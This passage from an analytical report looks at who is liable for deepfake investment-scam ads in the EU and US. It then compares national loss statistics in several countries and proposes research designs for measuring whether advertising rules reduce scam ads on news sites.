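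The existing rule covers only part of Petra's scam. It covers the landing page, which impersonates a business by copying a news outlet. The deepfake of the doctor might not break the rule unless he also represents a business, because the FTC left impersonation of individuals to a separate proposal. Either way, it is the scammers who break the rule. Legal Dive reports that the FTC left out a provision on companies that supply the means for impersonation, saying the provision needed further analysis.

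In September 2026 the FTC returned to the role of such companies in a notice. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the notice said that search engines, social media and other marketplaces had amplified impersonation scams, and that they "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those third parties are legitimate. The reference to optimisation is close to Forrest's argument and also describes much of what native networks do, although it isn't clear that the FTC means to include networks that place ads on other companies' sites.

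This was an advance notice, the earliest formal step towards a rule. Comments were due by November 30, 2026, according to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*. The FTC would next have to publish a proposed text and invite more comments. Companies would probably challenge a final rule in court, partly by arguing that an agency can't override Section 230.

Congress can change Section 230. The SCAM Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced in February 2026, would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to verify advertisers, with enforcement by the FTC and the states. The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over AI replicas of their voice and likeness, and would treat that right as intellectual property so that Section 230 doesn't block claims. The SCAM Act could prevent some scams, while the NO FAKES Act mainly gives rights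 to the person in the deepfake. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Petra's claim under each rule

In Petra's case, an identifiable company would have to pay only in fairly narrow circumstances:

| Rule | Who might pay | Notice needed | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA with national law | The network; the newspaper only in an obvious case | The network must know about the ad, or a close copy where courts follow Frankfurt | A national-law claim, the network's failure to act, and that the ad caused the loss |
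| EU refund for bank impersonation, probably from late 2028 | Her bank, which may recover the money from the network | Petra tells the bank and police; the network must already have known about the ad | That someone posed as her own bank, which didn't happen here |
| EU payment monitoring, probably from late 2028 | Her bank | None to the network | That she paid and lost money; the bank must prove the monitoring took place |
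| GDPR after *Russmedia* | Probably the network | None before publication | Usually a claim for the doctor: misuse of his data and resulting damage |
| AI Act | The scammer, as a fine | None | No compensation for Petra |
| Section 230 | Normally only the scammer | A notice usually makes no difference | That the scammer defrauded her |
| Forrest's argument | A network whose tools helped create the deception | Not strictly required, but useful evidence of negligence | The tool's contribution, negligence and that it caused the loss |
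| FTC or state action | A network that took part in deception | Depends on the law | The government proves the violation; any refund goes through it |

Proving which ad Petra saw could be as hard as finding a law that covers it. She may remember the newspaper and the doctor's face but not the date, and the ad will be long gone by the time she realises the broker is fake. The network's records could show which ads it served to her browser, if it kept them and a court ordered it to hand them over. American courts generally give plaintiffs more access to such evidence than most European ones, but not if they first dismiss the case under Section 230.

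Even a small share of liability could change what networks do. Confiant estimated that FizzCore needed about 6,700 impressions to produce one victim. At €5 per thousand, those impressions would earn the network, the newspaper and everyone else in the chain about €34 together. Petra lost €9,000, roughly 270 times as much. If the companies had to cover 1% of a loss like hers, they would owe €90 and lose money on the ad.

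That would also give them a reason to turn away some honest advertisers, especially small financial firms whose business isn't worth the risk. The liability could therefore apply only to companies that skipped an identity or licence check, or ignored a clear warning. A network that had carried out the checks and acted on clear warnings would then have a defence, and Petra would have to prove that a check was missed instead of having to show how an algorithm chose the ad.

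## Whether losses fell where the rules changed

Official figures show losses to investment scams falling in Taiwan, Australia and Singapore, and rising in Britain, where duties on paid ads haven't started, and in Japan, which has relied on requests. This pattern is only weak evidence that binding rules reduce losses. Australia's losses fell before its duties for platforms applied, and Singapore's fall depends on which version of last year's figure one uses. Only Taiwan had a large fall after a rule covering every advertiser, and several other measures began there at about the same time.

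Taiwan's figure is a percentage that Meta took from a police dashboard, according to mashdigi. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines reports from five Australian sources. For Britain, MoneyWeek gives a total from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, and McGachy's *£6.4M lost to investment fraud in Norfolk in 2025* (2026) gives the police total. Singapore's figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Japan's police figures, which cover investment fraud conducted mainly through social media, come from Jiji Press's *投資・ロマンス詐欺被害を初調査 昨年455億円、特殊詐欺上回る* (2024) and FORSMILE's *【SNSで「投資の話」を持ちかけられたら】広告だけでなく、投稿やDMからも始まる* (2026).

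| Series | Earlier losses | Latest losses | Main measure and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, police | Level in August 2024 | Over 70% lower by December 2025 | Verification of all advertisers on listed platforms, January 1, 2025 |
| Australia, combined | A$945.0m (2024) | A$837.7m (2025) | Scams Prevention Framework, July 1, 2026 |
| Britain, banks | About £158m (2024) | £221.5m (2025) | Google's licence check, September 6, 2021; duties on paid ads expected in 2027 |
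| Britain, police | No comparable total | £879.8m (2025) | As above |
| Singapore, police | S$178.9m (first half of 2025) | S$169.8m (first half of 2026) | Orders to Meta, September 24, 2025, and January 27, 2026 |
| Japan, police | ¥27.8bn (2023); ¥77.9bn (January to September 2025) | ¥99.1bn (January to September 2026) | Non-binding requests, June 21, 2024, and August 7, 2026 |

None of these totals isolates scams that began with an ad, a fake celebrity or a news site. Japan's police record how victims were first contacted, but the monthly breakdown counts cases, not money. Singapore's brief lists contact methods for all scams together, with no category for news sites. Australia's Scamwatch service groups websites, apps and social media into one "online" category.

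Investment scams cost HK$1.66 billion in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, and police said about 97% of them involved fake experts advertising on social media, according to 香港中通社's *香港上半年錄逾2萬宗騙案損失35億港元* (2026). Those fake experts were not necessarily celebrities. Action Fraud, Britain's former fraud reporting service, ranked celebrities by number of scam reports but gave no losses. Martin Lewis came first in 2022 and 2023, according to Which?'s *The celebrity ad scams you're most likely to see*.

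### Taiwan and Australia

Taiwan's 70% fall is better evidence of reduced harm than the digital ministry's count of ads, because it measures victims and their losses. It also appears to include fake investments whether or not they began with an ad. If scammers had replaced every blocked ad with an equally effective private message, the total would not have fallen. Scammers could still have moved to other kinds of fraud or to other countries.

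It is hard to credit advertiser verification with the whole fall in losses, because the fall is measured from August 2024, five months before verification became compulsory. Some of the improvement may have come before the requirement took effect. A single month is also an unreliable baseline, since losses might have been unusually high that August.

Taiwan's losses may have kept falling for other reasons. Taichung's police reported that losses to all fraud in the city were 40.89% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, the largest fall in the country. Verification applied throughout both periods, so its introduction can't easily explain the difference. Police there also broke up 269 fraud groups and set up more than 2,000 reporting points in banks and convenience stores. In about six weeks, reports from financial institutions saved residents almost NT$60 million. That is about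 2% of the NT$2.67 billion fall, so the reporting points can't explain much of it either.

Australia's losses to investment scams fell 11.4% in 2025, but the government did not designate digital platforms under its new law until May 2026, though some companies may have prepared early. Total scam losses rose 7.8%, and losses outside the five largest categories rose by about A$290 million. Scammers may have switched to other frauds, or the reporting services may have classified some cases differently.

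In the Scamwatch figures, losses that began with online contact rose 21.8% to A$158.5 million, while losses from phone calls fell by about a third. Australia therefore seems to have made more progress against scam calls than against online scams.

### Singapore's revised baseline

Singapore's police report that losses to investment scams fell 5.1% in the first half of 2026, to S$169.8 million from S$178.9 million a year earlier. But the police originally put the 2025 figure at S$145.4 million, according to Fintech News Singapore, and later raised it. The 2026 figure is 17% higher than that original one.

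If police later revise the 2026 figure by the same proportion, it will reach about S$209 million, and the fall will become a rise. The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) reports an earlier large revision, in which police raised their total for all scams in the first half of 2024 from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases.

The number of cases is probably a safer comparison, because the early 2025 case count for all scams barely changed between the two editions. Investment scam cases fell 16.2%, from 2,692 to 2,256, while the average loss rose from about S$66,500 to S$75,267. Singapore may have had fewer victims but larger average losses, which would fit rules that stop some of the ads but don't help people already talking to a scammer.

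### Britain and Japan

British banks recorded a 40% rise in investment scam losses in 2025. Police received 34,673 reports, 31% more than in 2024, with losses totalling £879.8 million, about four times the banks' total. The bank figure covers payments that customers authorised, while the police figure relies on what victims report. Adding the two totals would probably count many cases twice.

Reported losses can keep rising after a rule has started to work, because many victims don't realise at first that they have been defrauded. UK Finance says some investment losses reported in a given year come from cases that began in earlier years. Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* says many people discovered the fraud only when they checked their investments.

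Suppose 100 people a month fall for these ads, and each reports it six months later. A new rule then cuts the number to 50 a month from January 1. In the first year, police will receive 900 reports instead of 1,200, a fall of 25%, even though the rule has halved the fraud. In the second year they will receive 600.

Britain's rising losses also don't prove that Google's licence check failed, because the check covers only some of one company's ads. The National Crime Agency judges in its *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026) that the threat from fraud probably grew between 2023 and 2025, so losses might have been higher without the check.

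In Japan, losses in the first nine months of 2026 were more than three times those for all of 2023. The requests plainly didn't stop the growth. But FORSMILE's reading of a police chart shows that the number of cases that began with an ad has recently fallen sharply:

| First contact | January 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad | 434 (40.0%) | 586 (44.7%) | 106 (21.9%) |
| Direct message | 324 (29.9%) | 346 (26.4%) | 176 (36.4%) |
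| Post | 241 (22.2%) | 260 (19.8%) | 180 (37.3%) |

Cases involving ads, messages and posts all fell, but those involving messages and posts fell more slowly and so made up a larger share of the total. The case counts don't support the conclusion that scammers moved from ads to messages and posts. Some may still have switched methods while others gave up or went elsewhere.

The fall in ads began in April, four months before the government's joint request, so the request can't have started it. Police give no reason for the fall. The September figures are provisional, and later reports could narrow the gap.

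### What else changes the totals

Banks can reduce losses without stopping any ads. Payment Expert (2026) reports that British financial companies prevented 70p of every £1 of attempted fraud in 2025. If they had prevented 75p, losses would have fallen by about 17%, from 30p to 25p per £1 attempted, with no change in the ads. In Singapore, police and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026, more than the S$89.6 million fall in scam losses from the year before.

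A police raid on a call centre or a few large marketers could similarly reduce losses in many countries at once, including those with no new rules. Singapore also introduced caning for scam offences on December 30, 2025, between the two periods in the table.

Reported losses can rise or fall simply because the counting changes. Tokyo's police say that from April 1, 2026, "special fraud" includes social media investment and romance scams, so comparing the new total with an older one could show a big increase that comes only from the definition. The Japan Times figure of ¥127.2 billion for 2024 combines investment and romance scams, so it isn't comparable with the investment figures for other years.

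In Australia, the exchange that collects reports from banks no longer reveals which banks contribute, so an increase in its figures could mean more fraud or more banks reporting. The National Anti-Scam Centre also changed Scamwatch's categories in January 2026, just before the new duties began, though it plans to convert the 2025 data to match. Britain replaced Action Fraud with Report Fraud in December 2025, and an easier reporting service could increase the number of reports.

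Many victims never report. Australia's statistics bureau estimates that 71% of people who experienced a scam had contact with an authority about it. Many of the others probably lost little or nothing, but some people with large losses stay silent out of shame. A publicity campaign that persuaded them to report would raise the official total.

A rise in cryptocurrency prices makes a fake investment more believable and increases the value of any coins a victim sends. The second effect is limited in Singapore, where crypto losses fell 43% to S$65.5 million, because about 80% of those losses were in Tether and USD Coin, which are designed to stay worth one US dollar. The figure excludes people who sent money from a bank account to a fake crypto platform, so it misses many victims of the scams in this kind of ad.

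### Which measures come closest to harm

Governments and companies use six main measures to judge whether their work is succeeding:

| Measure | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ads removed | Shows how much a platform is doing | Rises if scammers buy more ads |
| User reports | Cheap and quick to collect | Fall if fakes become more convincing |
| Search results | Outsiders can check them | A platform can clean up the searches they use |
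| Impressions of scam ads | Show how many chances scammers had | Miss ads that nobody identifies as scams |
| Victims | Count people who were harmed | Late and incomplete; people forget where they saw the ad |
| Money lost | Shows how serious the harm was | A few large cases can dominate |

The number of victims and the amount of money lost are the closest measures of harm, and it helps to have both. For example, Singapore's losses from "social media impersonation", which mostly involves fraudsters posing as friends and relatives, rose 71.3% in the first half of 2026, but one person accounted for about S$2.1 million of the S$3.9 million. Without that case, losses would have fallen even though the number of victims rose by almost half. Neither figure measures the distress or debt that follows, and a diabetic who stops taking a real medicine may not appear in any fraud statistics.

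For testing an advertising rule, impressions are more useful, because they change as soon as the ads do. The measures are related:

money lost = impressions × victims per impression × average loss per victim

An advertising rule mainly affects how many times scam ads are seen, while better deepfakes could raise the share of viewers who lose money and bank checks could lower the average loss. Suppose a rule cut impressions by 20% and the share of viewers who lost money stayed the same, but the average loss rose by 13%, about as much as it did for Singapore's investment scams. Total losses would then fall by about 10%, so judging the rule by losses alone would underestimate its effect by half.

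Platforms could publish the number of impressions each ad received before they identified it as a scam. This would be much more informative than the number of ads removed, which gives an ad nobody saw the same weight as one a million people saw.

### Comparing places with and without a rule

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if it includes somewhere the rule didn't apply. The closest example for an advertising rule is Meta's internal testing of verification, with falls of up to 29%, but Meta hasn't published the details.

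Singapore's first order to Meta covered Facebook. In the first half of 2026, scam cases in Singapore that began on Facebook fell 35.9%, compared with 16.2% on TikTok and 10.3% on Instagram. The larger fall on Facebook is consistent with the order having helped. But these cases include fake-job and online shopping scams, which face matching wouldn't stop, and Facebook may already have been improving faster than the others. Cases on Carousell, an online marketplace, rose 17.1%, so some scammers may have moved there.

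The public evidence on Google's British licence check is weaker, because Google reported a decline without giving a figure or comparison. Google already has the data for a better test. It introduced the check in different countries at different times, so researchers could compare countries that had it with those still waiting. They could also compare financial ads with ads in the same country for fake health cures, which the check doesn't cover.

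### How to measure an effect on news sites

No measure in the table gives intermediaries a clear duty to keep scam ads off news sites, so even perfect loss figures couldn't show whether one works. A study would need to start before such a duty takes effect, because nobody can check later which ads were running.

Researchers could visit the same news sites every day for several months before and after, in the regulated country and in a similar country without the duty. They would need ordinary home connections and phones in each country, since cloaking may hide the ads from a data centre. They should save every ad, its landing page and the record of who served it. The people judging the ads shouldn't know which country or period each one came from. The effect would then be:

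effect = change in the regulated country − change in the comparison country

Suppose scam ads fell from 10 to 5 in every 10,000 ads in the regulated country, and from 10 to 8 in the other. The estimated effect of the regulation would be a fall of 3 per 10,000, because 2 of the 5 scam ads that disappeared would probably have disappeared anyway.

Because these rates are so small, researchers would need about 47,000 ads from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per 10,000 in one country, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. They would need more to allow for the comparison country and for campaigns that arrive in bursts. This is still practical, since the crawl of 450 news sites collected 186,124 distinct ad addresses in five months.

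A crawl can't show whether anyone lost money, so police and banks would also have to ask victims where they saw the ad. Their forms should list news sites separately from social media, and distinguish ads from posts and messages. They should also record the site that carried the ad separately from the news brand on the landing page. Otherwise, someone who clicked an ad on Yahoo and read a fake BBC article might report seeing the ad on the BBC.

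Victims' memories are unreliable, but their browser histories may still contain the landing page's address and the time of the visit. Investigators could match that address to one the crawler saved, or ask the ad network which ad it showed then. Records seized from call centres could also help, because the centres use software that logs which marketer supplied each victim.

The British and Australian duties due to take full effect in 2027 leave out news sites, so the first useful test may be whether scam ads increase on those sites once Facebook and Google Search become harder for scammers to use. Researchers can test this if they begin crawling British and Australian news sites before the duties take full effect.
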